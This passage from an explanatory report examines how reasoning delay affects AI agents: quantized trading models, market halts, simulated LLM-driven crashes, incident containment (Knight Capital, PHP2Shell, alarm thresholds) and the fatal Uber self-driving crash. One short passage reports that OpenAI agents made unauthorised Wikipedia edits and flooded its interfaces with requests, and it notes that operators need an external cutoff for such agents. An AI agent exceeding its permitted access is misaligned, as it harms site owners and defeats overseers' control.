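Kang and colleagues also wanted to make a given model faster without switching to a smaller one. A model's calculations run faster if each number takes up fewer bits, but rounding then introduces errors. Going from 16 bits to 8 usually does little harm, while going to 4 often ruins the answers. Their method, FPX, uses 4 bits only in the parts of the model that tolerate it. It runs each layer at both precisions on sample text and calculates the relative error

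$$\varepsilon_l = \frac{\lVert A_l^{16} - A_l^{4} \rVert}{\lVert A_l^{16} \rVert}$$

where *A* is the output of layer *l* at 16 or 4 bits. The user chooses what share of the layers to convert, and FPX converts those with the smallest errors and leaves the rest at 8 bits. Each converted layer saves about the same amount of time, so FPX only has to consider which conversions do the least damage.

| Model size | Precision | Response time | Return in one day |
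|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | FPX, 20% of layers at 4 bits | 0.71 s | 26.5% |
| 14 billion | 8 bits | 0.80 s | 23.1% |
| 14 billion | 16 bits | 1.30 s | 17.2% |
| 7 billion | 16 bits | 0.62 s | −3.3% |
| 7 billion | FPX, 10% of layers at 4 bits | 0.39 s | −7.3% |
| 7 billion | 8 bits | 0.39 s | −12.9% |

The large model made more money as it got faster, but the medium-sized one lost money at every speed. Kang and colleagues explain that smaller models often missed profitable patterns or gave unusable answers, and that responding faster can increase the losses of a model that decides badly.

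### The best point lies in the middle

The fighting game Street Fighter rewards speed more than trading does, and judgement less. Kang and colleagues had models play it against each other in real time. A 3-billion-parameter model that responded in 0.20 seconds ranked first, ahead of a 7-billion-parameter model that took 0.35 seconds and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that took 0.14. Each move takes about 0.2 seconds to play out, so a model gains nothing by responding faster than that.

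Extra speed eventually stopped helping in both settings. The next table shows the results as FPX converted more of each model to 4 bits. The trading results are for the 14-billion-parameter model, and the Street Fighter results are for the 3-billion-parameter model playing against an uncompressed copy of itself.

| Layers at 4 bits | Trading: response time | Trading: return | Street Fighter: response time | Street Fighter: matches won |
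|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 s | 23.1% | 0.222 s | 72.5% |
| 20% | 0.71 s | 26.5% | 0.207 s | 77.5% |
| 30% | – | – | 0.200 s | 80.0% |
| 40% | 0.62 s | 12.9% | 0.192 s | 62.5% |
| 60% | 0.56 s | 0% | 0.178 s | 12.5% |

At 40 per cent, the trading model saved another 0.09 seconds but lost half its return. At 60 per cent, it stopped working and earned nothing, which was still better than the working 7-billion-parameter model, which lost money. The best setting therefore lies between the fastest and the most accurate, as in the loss model for thinking time.

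Where that point lies is less certain. The models played 40 matches per pairing, so the rise from 72.5 to 80 per cent represents three extra wins, which could easily be luck. The trading results come from one day, and Kang and colleagues report only the best FPX setting for each model, chosen on the same data they used to score it. The steep losses at high compression are much more convincing than the small gains at lower compression. All of these models answered within about a second, without long reasoning, so the study is evidence about which model to use when time is short, but it doesn't show how long a given model should think.

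### How far this is from high-frequency trading

HFTBench simulates trading at a much slower speed than real high-frequency trading. Its best model took 0.71 seconds, more than 70,000 times as long as a typical race in London. Data with one price per second can't show who would have won such a race. Kang and colleagues themselves note that other traders close price gaps within milliseconds.

The linear price advantage also understates the penalty for being slow. An agent that responds halfway through the period still keeps half the benefit, whereas in a race for a stale quote the winner can take everything. A return of 26.5 per cent a day, repeated for five days, would more than triple an investor's money. No one could expect a language model to earn that on a real exchange, where faster firms would have taken the same opportunities first.

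Xia, You and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies, that a trade is invalid if computing the decision takes longer than the opportunity lasts, however good the reasoning. They consider agents that reason step by step and check their own reasoning to be suited to trading that can tolerate a delay of seconds. Agents that plan ahead in more depth are, in their view, better used for decisions over minutes or hours, such as how to divide money among industries.

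### Where language-model agents actually trade

Language-model agents already trade for the public, mostly at this slower pace. The US broker Robinhood (2026) let customers connect their own agents from May 2026, and over 150,000 had opened accounts for them by late September. Robinhood then introduced agents in its own app. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that users can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to 卜 in *睡着觉也能炒股？* ("Trade stocks even while asleep?"), the agent needs the user's approval for each trade by default. A planned feature will let it repeat a routine, such as checking the market every morning or running a strategy overnight.

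Academic designs can be slow too. In TradingAgents, several model instances play analysts, researchers and a trader, who discuss a stock before the trader decides. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports a median of more than 240 seconds per decision across five runs of the system's fastest configuration.

A rough calculation shows how much the price might move during such delays. If price changes are random, their typical size grows with the square root of time. For a share that typically moves by 2 per cent in a trading day of 6.5 hours:

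| Delay | Typical price move | Move on a $10,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 seconds, the best model in HFTBench | 0.01% | $1 |
| 4 minutes, TradingAgents | 0.2% | $20 |
| 1 hour, a user who approves the trade late | 0.8% | $78 |

Random price moves go in the agent's favour as often as against it, so on average they cost nothing. Delay becomes expensive when the agent trades on news that other people have also read, because the price then tends to move in the predicted direction before the order arrives. A four-minute delay hardly matters for an agent that rebalances a pension portfolio every month, but it may wipe out the whole gain for one that buys after a surprisingly good earnings report.

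### Whether the tests count thinking time

Many tests of trading agents ignore the time an agent takes to produce an order. Kang and colleagues point out that FinMem and FinAgent, two earlier trading agents, were tested on historical data without accounting for response time. Xia and colleagues warn against assuming that an agent produces its order instantly and trades at the closing price. Of the 80 studies in their survey that tested complete trading systems, only 47 stated how and when orders would go through, and even those may not have accounted for the model's thinking time.

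Some newer tests include delay but use long intervals between decisions. In *LiveMACE* (2026), agents trade pretend money in live stock and cryptocurrency markets, where prices keep moving while the agents reason. But they make decisions every four hours, 60 times as long as TradingAgents takes to make one, so slow reasoning puts them at little disadvantage. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) calls its agent every five minutes on recorded markets where people bet on future events. An agent as slow as TradingAgents would spend most of each interval thinking.

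*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) describes TradeArena, a simulator that can delay orders, fill them only partly or reject them. However, the delay is a setting of the simulator, and the main comparison of language models replays stored responses, so a model that thought for five minutes would do no worse than one that gave the same answer in five seconds. Xue does not claim that delays of up to an hour have much effect on the weekly decisions in one experiment, and treats a separate experiment with hourly decisions as the stronger test.

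### Making speed matter less

An exchange can also change its rules so that slower traders lose less money. A *speed bump* delays incoming orders by a short, fixed time. The US exchange IEX uses a delay of 350 millionths of a second, which gives its own system time to update the prices of certain standing orders before a faster trader can reach them. This helps against rivals who are only slightly faster, but an agent that takes 0.7 seconds to react, 2,000 times as long as the delay, still can't cancel its quote in time.

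In a *batch auction*, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. Suppose several fast traders want the agent's 100 shares at the stale price of $50.02. In a continuous market, the first trader to arrive gets them at that price. In an auction, arriving first brings no advantage, so the traders outbid each other and the price rises to almost $50.12. The agent loses very little, even if it doesn't notice the news for several minutes. This works only if at least two traders know the new value and compete for the shares. A batch auction also can't help an agent that places a new order for a reason that no longer holds.

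Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating races for stale quotes through market design would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent. The estimate is for markets as a whole, so it is little help in predicting how much a language-model agent would gain.

A *trading halt* temporarily stops all trading in a share or contract, usually after a sharp price move. It helps slower participants only if it lasts long enough for them to finish thinking.

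### The five-second pause of May 2010

The best-known short halt came during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account by the two US market regulators, which says that at 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster when other traders increased the volume.

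By 2:45:28, the E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent, and offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day. An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised, and the E-mini rose 6.4 per cent in the next 23 minutes.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, argued that the pause worked because it gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. Kirilenko and colleagues also favour short pauses. They found that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last few contracts at each price ahead of slower traders. Nobody can do this during a pause, and an auction at the end lets buyers return together. But the recovery followed a single pause, so nobody can know whether prices would have recovered without it.

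Such a pause in one market can't protect people whose automatic orders are in another. Trading in individual shares continued during the E-mini pause, and many investors had standing instructions to sell if prices fell. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

The best length for a pause is also disputable. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. If a price falls for good reason, a brief pause may only postpone the rest of the fall, while a long one prevents people from selling when they urgently need to. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it begins. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes a current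 rule that pauses trading for two minutes if a US share-index contract moves by more than 3.5 per cent within an hour overnight.

Neither pause would be long enough for an agent that needs four minutes per decision. US exchanges also pause trading in individual shares for five minutes, which would be long enough. In Wang and Saxena's model of this rule for shares in large companies, the price may not move more than 5 per cent from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

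The rule was tested in a simulated market with up to 800 language-model agents, each holding 300 shares and making a decision every 240 seconds. A fake headline about a fraud investigation lowered the price by only 0.1 per cent by itself, but when the agents read it, most sold all their shares in a single order. With 300 or more agents, the price fell by at least 5 per cent in every run. The five-minute pause didn't start in any of the 300 runs with a headline, perhaps because the average price fell too, so the price never stayed at the limit long enough.

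The number of shares alone doesn't explain the crash. Four hundred agents held 120,000 shares between them and placed their orders within about four minutes. In the same market, a program that sold the same number of shares over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6 per cent. The simulated market resembles the market for a thinly traded share, so the market for a heavily traded share could absorb many more such agents.

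Automatic rules outside the language model did prevent these crashes. One froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually fast fall, and another barred any agent that had lost more than 3 per cent from further trading. Both rules could take effect before the model produced its output. None of the 15 published designs that Wang and Saxena examined describes a halt that works this way.

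## Incidents that do damage until someone intervenes

An outage, a break-in or a runaway program keeps doing damage until somebody stops it, whereas a bad trade usually loses money once. If an online shop starts charging customers twice, an engineer can switch off payments immediately and look for the bug afterwards. This is *containment*, a step that limits the damage even if nobody knows the cause. An AI agent doing the engineer's job can contain an incident in the same way.

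### Containing before diagnosing

Google trains the engineers who keep its services running to limit the damage from a major outage before looking for the root cause. According to Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, they should ignore any instinct to start with the cause and first make the system work as well as it can under the circumstances. They might send traffic from a broken group of servers to working ones, or switch off some features to reduce the load. If overload is spreading from server to server, they might turn users away altogether. If a bug is corrupting data, freezing the whole system may be better than letting the corruption continue.

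These steps work against many causes, so the engineer can choose one before knowing the cause. Google compares this to the training of pilots, who learn to keep the plane flying before they troubleshoot. New engineers often find the approach counterintuitive, particularly if they used to develop products.

Containment can also make diagnosis harder. Restarting a server may end the fault but erase data in memory that might have revealed the cause. Google therefore recommends saving evidence such as logs, even when speed matters. The response should also match the severity of the problem, since a fault that affects one user and has a workaround doesn't justify shutting down a service.

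An intruder, unlike an ordinary fault, can react to what the defender does. If an intruder has stolen five passwords and the defender blocks one, the intruder learns that somebody is watching and may switch to the other four or start destroying data. The defender therefore has reason to find out how far the intruder has got before acting, but only if this can be done quickly. Otherwise, a broader step, such as disconnecting the affected server, may be safer than blocking individual passwords.

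### What containment is worth

In the earlier loss model, a wrong decision cost 1,000 and each second of delay cost *c*. At *c* = 10, the agent did best to stop thinking after 8.8 seconds, with an expected loss of 198. Now suppose that the agent can immediately reduce the damage from 10 per second to 1:

| | Thinking time | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No containment | 8.8 s | 198 |
| Containment, same thinking time | 8.8 s | 119 |
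| Containment, best thinking time | 31.8 s | 52 |

Containment provides a benefit of up to 146 here, minus any harm it causes. Slowing the damage provides 79, and using the extra time to make a better decision provides the other 67, so an agent that contains the damage and then rushes the repair loses almost half the benefit. The agent should think longer after containment because containment reduces the damage from delay without changing the damage from a wrong decision.

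Containment is worth less to an agent that reasons faster. Its value falls to about 104 if τ, the constant for how quickly reasoning reduces error, is 5 seconds instead of 10.

The agent has little time to decide whether to contain the incident. Every second before containment takes effect adds 9 to the loss, so after about 16 seconds the whole benefit of 146 is gone. Someone therefore has to work out the options in advance, so that the agent only has to pick one.

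Containment can be worthwhile even if the alarm may be false. Suppose it costs 20 each time, for example because customers can't pay for a few minutes, and prevents a loss of 146 when the incident is real. The expected benefit exceeds the cost if the probability of a real incident is above 20/146, or about 14 per cent, so the agent can act long before it is sure that anything is wrong.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

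On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market while its staff tried to find out why. It ultimately lost over $460 million, or about $170,000 for each second that the orders continued. The most detailed account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the market's regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

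The faulty program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was meant to stop Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg on eight servers. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. When customers' orders arrived with that setting on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the customers had all their shares because its counter no longer worked. It produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

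Knight had a chance to prevent this. From about 8 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw a large position building in one account. The account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring tool also fell behind when trading was heavy, so they were working from outdated figures.

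That account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of $2.5 million for each second of the incident. Even if the positions had grown at only a tenth of that rate at first, an automatic stop at $2 million would have taken effect after about eight seconds. A limit that low might also have stopped some legitimate trading, but at the average rate even a $100 million limit would have stopped trading after 40 seconds.

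Instead, the technology team tried to find and fix the problem while the program was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse, because those servers then started running the faulty Power Peg code too. The mistake was understandable, since the trouble had begun just after an update and Google advises engineers to look at recent changes when they search for a cause. The SEC doesn't give the time of this attempt, so its share of the loss is unknown.

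Disconnecting the program would have stopped the orders whatever their cause. It would also have interrupted legitimate business, since the program normally handled at least 1 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares, but the interruption would probably have cost little compared with $170,000 a second. Knight had no procedure for such incidents, and the SEC concluded that the firm's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

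Knight did have automatic stops elsewhere. Some strategies in one trading group shut down when they passed a limit on profit or loss. After another desk lost nearly $7.5 million in 2011 by trading on leftover test data, Knight made that desk's system stop offering prices after each trade. But Knight didn't consider whether its other systems needed similar protection, and it had no way to test whether they were using stale data. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013).

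### Checking that the damage has slowed

Knight's failed fix points to a danger in the loss model. An agent that believes it has contained the damage will think for longer, which increases the loss if it is wrong. Suppose a containment step reduces the damage from 10 per second to 1 in three cases out of four, but doubles it to 20 in the fourth. If the agent then thinks for 31.8 seconds in every case, it loses 656 in the bad case and 203 on average, which is slightly worse than with no containment.

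If the agent notices immediately that the damage has increased and reverses the step, the average loss falls to 88. The agent can do this without knowing the cause. At Knight, comparing the orders going into the program with those coming out would have been enough, and the SEC names the lack of such a check as one of the firm's failures. Repeating the check after each attempted fix would have shown whether the fix was helping.

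An agent should also keep a record of its changes and make them one at a time where it can. If it restarts a server, blocks an address and reverses an update at once, it can't tell which step helped and may have trouble undoing any that did harm.

### Setting the alarm

An agent can't contain an incident it hasn't noticed. But most odd readings are harmless, so treating every one as an incident would mostly produce false alarms. *Sequential detection* is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. Its methods test after each observation whether the evidence so far is strong enough to raise an alarm.

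A standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running score:

$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right)$$

Here *x*ₙ is the latest observation, *f*₁ is its probability during an incident, and *f*₀ is its probability in normal operation. Observations that are more likely during an incident than in normal operation raise the score, and the others lower it, though never below zero. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold *h*.

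A website might normally fail to answer 1 per cent of requests, but 10 per cent during an incident. Each failure then adds ln(0.10/0.01), or 2.3, to the score, and each success subtracts about 0.1. With a threshold of 10.5, five failures in a row trigger the alarm, while the successes that follow an occasional failure soon bring the score back down.

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays the real ones. In normal operation, the average number of observations before a false alarm is at least exp(*h*). During an incident, detection takes roughly *h*/*D* observations, where *D* is the average amount that each observation adds to the score. The table assumes ten requests per second:

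| Average time between false alarms (at least) | Delay if failures rise from 1% to 10% | Delay if failures rise from 1% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 s | 4.5 min |
| 1 day | 9 s | 5.8 min |
| 30 days | 12 s | 7.3 min |

To have very few false alarms, the operator must wait a few extra seconds when the incident is obvious, but nearly three minutes when it is subtle. The damage continues during that wait. Intrusions are often closer to the subtle case because intruders try to make their activity look normal.

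The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If incidents begin at an average rate of ρ per second, a false alarm costs *K*, and the system makes *m* observations per second, the average cost per second is approximately

$$\rho\,c\,\frac{h}{mD} + K\,m\,e^{-h}$$

The first term is the damage done before detection, and the second is the cost of false alarms. The sum is lowest at

$$h^* = \ln\frac{K\,m^2 D}{\rho\,c}$$

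If the loss from containment, *K*, falls to a tenth, the best threshold drops by ln 10, or about 2.3. The operator then accepts about ten times as many false alarms and detects the subtle incident about a minute sooner. Reversible containment therefore helps even before an incident begins, because it allows a more sensitive alarm.

### Acting on a suspicion

A related approach treats the response to an intrusion as an *optimal stopping* problem. At each step, the defender either keeps watching or stops and contains the suspected attack. The defender updates the probability of an intrusion after each piece of evidence. In the basic version, the best rule is to contain the suspected attack as soon as that probability passes a threshold.

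Suppose the next batch of evidence will arrive in ten seconds, and containment would reduce the damage from 10 per second to 1. Waiting then adds 90 to the loss if the intrusion is real. If it isn't, containing now wastes 20. With a probability *b* of an intrusion, containing now is better whenever

$$90\,b > 20\,(1-b)$$

which means whenever *b* is above about 18 per cent. This holds even if the next batch would settle the question completely. Real evidence is weaker than that, so the true threshold is lower still.

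A defender can reach such a threshold quickly. If 1 per cent of sessions of a certain kind are intrusions, and a particular alert is 30 times as likely in an intrusion as in a normal session, a single alert raises the probability of an intrusion to 23 per cent. The defender should then contain the session, even though it is probably legitimate. Milder measures should have lower thresholds. Asking a user to log in again does almost no harm, but disconnecting a hospital's records system could hurt patients, so disconnection needs much stronger evidence.

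Attackers can exploit a fixed threshold by working slowly enough to stay below it, or by deliberately setting off the alarm so that the defender shuts down a healthy service. If an agent disconnects a server at the first sign of trouble, anyone who can fake that sign can take the server offline. Any estimate of the harm from false alarms therefore has to include the ones an attacker would cause on purpose.

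### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In October 2026, many organisations contained a suspected danger before they knew how serious it was. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, could let an attacker run programs on a web server without a password. The security firm Calif and OpenAI had reported the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, privately in August, and PHP's developers planned to release a fix on Wednesday 21 October. But details leaked the day before, as Geo News reported in *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026).

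The US National Security Agency told organisations to install the fix immediately or take vulnerable systems offline. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice, according to *Your website probably runs PHP. Get it patched today* (Heaton, 2026). *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reports that several governments took sites offline before the fix came out. The Dutch digital identity service DigiD and the Belgian foreign ministry's websites went offline as a precaution, although Belgium's cybersecurity centre had recorded no attacks on Belgian sites.

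How much time defenders had was unclear. The available figures come mostly from companies that sell protection against attacks:

- Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, quotes these figures from the company's chief executive.
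- A researcher at the security start-up Tolmo told CNBC that his team had built a working attack in less than a day.
- Greig reports that most attackers can create one in under an hour with the help of AI, in a passage based on an interview with a researcher at the security firm Detectify.

The attacks turned out to be harder to carry out than many people feared. On 22 October, German, Dutch and Japanese officials told reporters that they hadn't seen one succeed. The vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency said that planners had expected attackers to move much faster. Some attacks succeeded later, but not on a mass scale, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

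Experts disagree about how much the shutdowns helped. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, describes a wave of mass hacks as largely averted. Hunt (2026), in *Weekly Update 527*, doubts that the strong response explains the mild outcome, because many neglected websites whose owners did nothing also seem to have escaped. Hunt's argument is persuasive evidence that the flaws were hard to exploit on a typical site, but it is weaker evidence about banks and ministries, which attackers would have tried harder to break into.

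Nobody knew the outcome on 21 October, so it also can't show whether the shutdowns were reasonable. For example, a shop that earns $2,000 an hour and needs ten hours to install the fix would lose up to $20,000 by going offline. If a break-in would cost it $1 million, going offline is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in during those ten hours is above 2 per cent. With the flaws public and attempts rising fast, 2 per cent was a plausible estimate. A day later, the officials' reports justified a lower estimate, and a shop that was still offline had good reason to reconsider.

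A shutdown is harder to justify for a service like DigiD, because much of the harm falls on people who need to log in to a government website. A narrower step would be better if it worked. Heaton mentions a single PHP setting that served as a stopgap against the original flaws and left the site running. Cloudflare also released a temporary filter for some of its customers.

Organisations that could install the fix could easily reverse containment. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took several systems offline until it could patch them safely (Alion, 2026, *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取* ["Wikimedia takes some systems offline as a precaution, Wikipedia briefly inaccessible"]). Its status page listed the maintenance as complete by 00:30 UTC on 22 October (EconoTimes, 2026, *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work*).

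Other sites had no such end point, because only PHP 8.2 and newer received the fix, and the Detectify researcher estimated that about half of all PHP websites run older versions. The owner of an older site could take it offline, but would still have to upgrade it before bringing it back. An agent that takes a temporary measure to contain a problem should therefore also record what has to happen before it restores the service, or the measure may last indefinitely.

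A site that was patched or taken offline on 21 October might already have been compromised. Amazon found that someone had tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the announcement, and advised organisations to investigate from that date. Owners still had to check for intruders, but once a site was offline or patched, they could take days to do it.

### Testing an agent on incidents

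People made the decisions at Knight and in the PHP emergency, so neither case shows how well an AI agent would respond. A test of that has to let the damage continue while the agent reasons. It should record when the agent contained the damage as well as when it found the cause, because scoring only correct diagnoses can favour an agent that allows more damage.

Suppose an outage does 10 units of damage per minute. Agent A looks for the cause straight away and repairs the fault after 6 minutes in 90 per cent of cases. Agent B takes 1 minute to reduce the damage to 1 unit per minute, and repairs the fault after 10 minutes in 70 per cent of cases. When either agent fails, a person needs another 30 minutes to finish the repair.

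| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct repairs | 90% | 70% |
| Average damage before the agent finishes | 60 | 19 |
| Average damage while a person takes over | 30 | 9 |
| Total | 90 | 28 |

Agent A wins on correct repairs and on speed of repair, but does more than three times as much damage.

The test should also count harmful interventions. If agent B sometimes shuts down a healthy database, and each mistake adds 500 to the damage, it loses its advantage once this happens in more than about 12 per cent of incidents. The average can also hide a rare disaster, so evaluators should report the worst cases separately. An agent that contains a thousand small faults perfectly and then does what Knight's engineers did could lose more in that one incident than it saved in all the others.

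The runaway program may itself be an agent. According to *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (Markovic, 2026), Wikimedia reported in October 2026 that OpenAI agents had made unauthorised edits to its wikis and sent millions of automated requests to its public interfaces. Containment then can't depend on the agent's own reasoning, so the operator needs a way to cut off the agent's access from outside, and a test should measure how long that takes.

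## What the agent does while it is still thinking

How much harm ten seconds of thought can do depends on what the agent does in the meantime. A delivery drone that hovers for ten seconds uses a little battery charge. If it keeps flying at 15 metres per second, it travels 150 metres before making a new decision, and if its motors stop, it falls. The cost of delay in the loss model, *c*, therefore depends on the default action as well as the surroundings. A designer can lower *c* by choosing a better default, without making the agent think faster.

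### Five default actions

| Default action | Example | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the current plan | A car follows its lane at the same speed | Something may have entered its path |
| Hold the current state | A drone hovers; a trading agent keeps its shares | Holding uses up a reserve, or the state gets worse by itself |
| Stop | A delivery robot stands still | It blocks other people, or needs constant control to stay safe |
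| Retreat | A robot backs out of a doorway | The way back is no longer clear, or undoing earlier steps does damage |
| Hand over to a person | A car asks its driver to take the wheel | The person is absent or distracted, or has too little time |

None of these defaults is safe everywhere, and the best choice can change within seconds. Even stopping can be unsafe. The delivery robots in *RT-Safe* had most of their collisions while standing still. A designer can also combine defaults. For example, a car might briefly follow its lane, then slow down, and finally stop at the side of the road. In a security incident, containment serves as the default. A reflex policy can also choose small steps while a slower planner works.

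### Why doing nothing is a poor baseline

Research on *side-effect penalties* ran into a similar problem. Such a penalty lowers an agent's reward when it changes the world more than its task requires, for example by breaking a vase on the way to the door. To measure the change, the designer needs a *baseline*, which is a state to compare the actual one with. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, defines two simple baselines for time *t*:

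$$s_t^b = s_0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_t^b = T_\varnothing^{\,t}(s_0)$$

One baseline for judging the agent's effects is the state in which it started. This baseline penalizes the agent for changes that other people make, which gives it a reason to prevent or undo them. Another baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing for *t* steps. An agent that has already acted then has a reason to reverse what it did, even if the reversal is harmful. Making retreat the default action has the same weakness. For example, if an agent has moved half of a company's files to a new server and moves them back while it thinks, it may overwrite work that staff have saved since the first move.

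Another option is to compare each action with doing nothing from the previous step onwards. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. The agent therefore receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Starting the comparison earlier may not help. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that the car is already moving at the start if the agent takes over from a human driver. Experts could write a safe baseline by hand, such as following the road, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. The 2021 paper calls safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

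These papers are about how to score an agent's actions and don't cover thinking time. Their argument still applies to a slow agent, because an agent that is already in control can't choose to have no effect. If an agent driving a car sends no new steering command on a bend, the wheels keep their last angle and the car leaves the road.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

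Uber had programmed the car to hold back emergency braking for one second after it recognised a hazard, a feature called *action suppression*. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator in the driver's seat could take over. Uber added the feature because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The car would then brake hard only if this would prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

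The last column of the timeline shows roughly what constant deceleration would have stopped the car before the point of impact, calculated from the recorded speeds. It ignores the time that brakes take to build up force. Uber's software could brake at 7 m/s² at most, and the car could reach about 9 m/s² on that road.

| Time before impact | Speed | What the software did | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
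| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Detected the woman, but classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | 1.8 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | 2.7 m/s² at 3.8 s |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | Classified her as a stationary bicycle outside the car's path | 4.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the lane, and planned to steer around it | 6.8 m/s² |
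| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Predicted a bicycle directly in the car's path; action suppression began | 8.4 m/s² |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | Action suppression ended; the software sounded an alert and began a plan for gradual slowing | Impossible |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator took the steering wheel | Impossible |

The car travelled about 19 metres during the suppression. It lost a little speed, but only because it was already slowing for a planned right turn.

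The software failed to predict the woman's path partly because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. After each change, it treated her as a new object with no known movement. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

Removing the suppression alone would not have been enough. When the suppression began, the software could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limit, so its rules would still have called for gradual slowing, only a second earlier. The default action in the preceding 4.4 seconds mattered more. The car continued at full speed while the software kept reclassifying something it had detected at the side of its lane. Braking at a third of the permitted maximum from the first detection would have stopped the car in time.

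Less braking might also have been enough, since the woman was walking out of the car's path. The car came with Volvo's own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies thought the radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, with its system braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed her in 17 because slowing down gave her time to get across, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked.

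Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle had run into the car from behind, and needless hard braking would make such collisions more likely. But if the alarm is false, slowing gently does much less harm than an emergency stop, so a car can start slowing on weaker evidence.

The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. As contributing factors, it found that Uber had assessed safety risks inadequately, overseen its operators ineffectively and lacked measures against complacency, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's drug impairment, her crossing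 away from a crosswalk, and weak oversight of testing by Arizona's transport department. The board did not list action suppression as a cause or contributing factor, but it did find that ruling out emergency braking for unavoidable crashes had increased the risk. After the crash, Uber changed that rule so that the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed, even if this could only reduce the impact.

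### Handing over to someone who isn't ready

Uber relied on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency but gave her no alert when the suppression began. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. An alert at the start of the suppression would have come only 1.2 seconds before impact.

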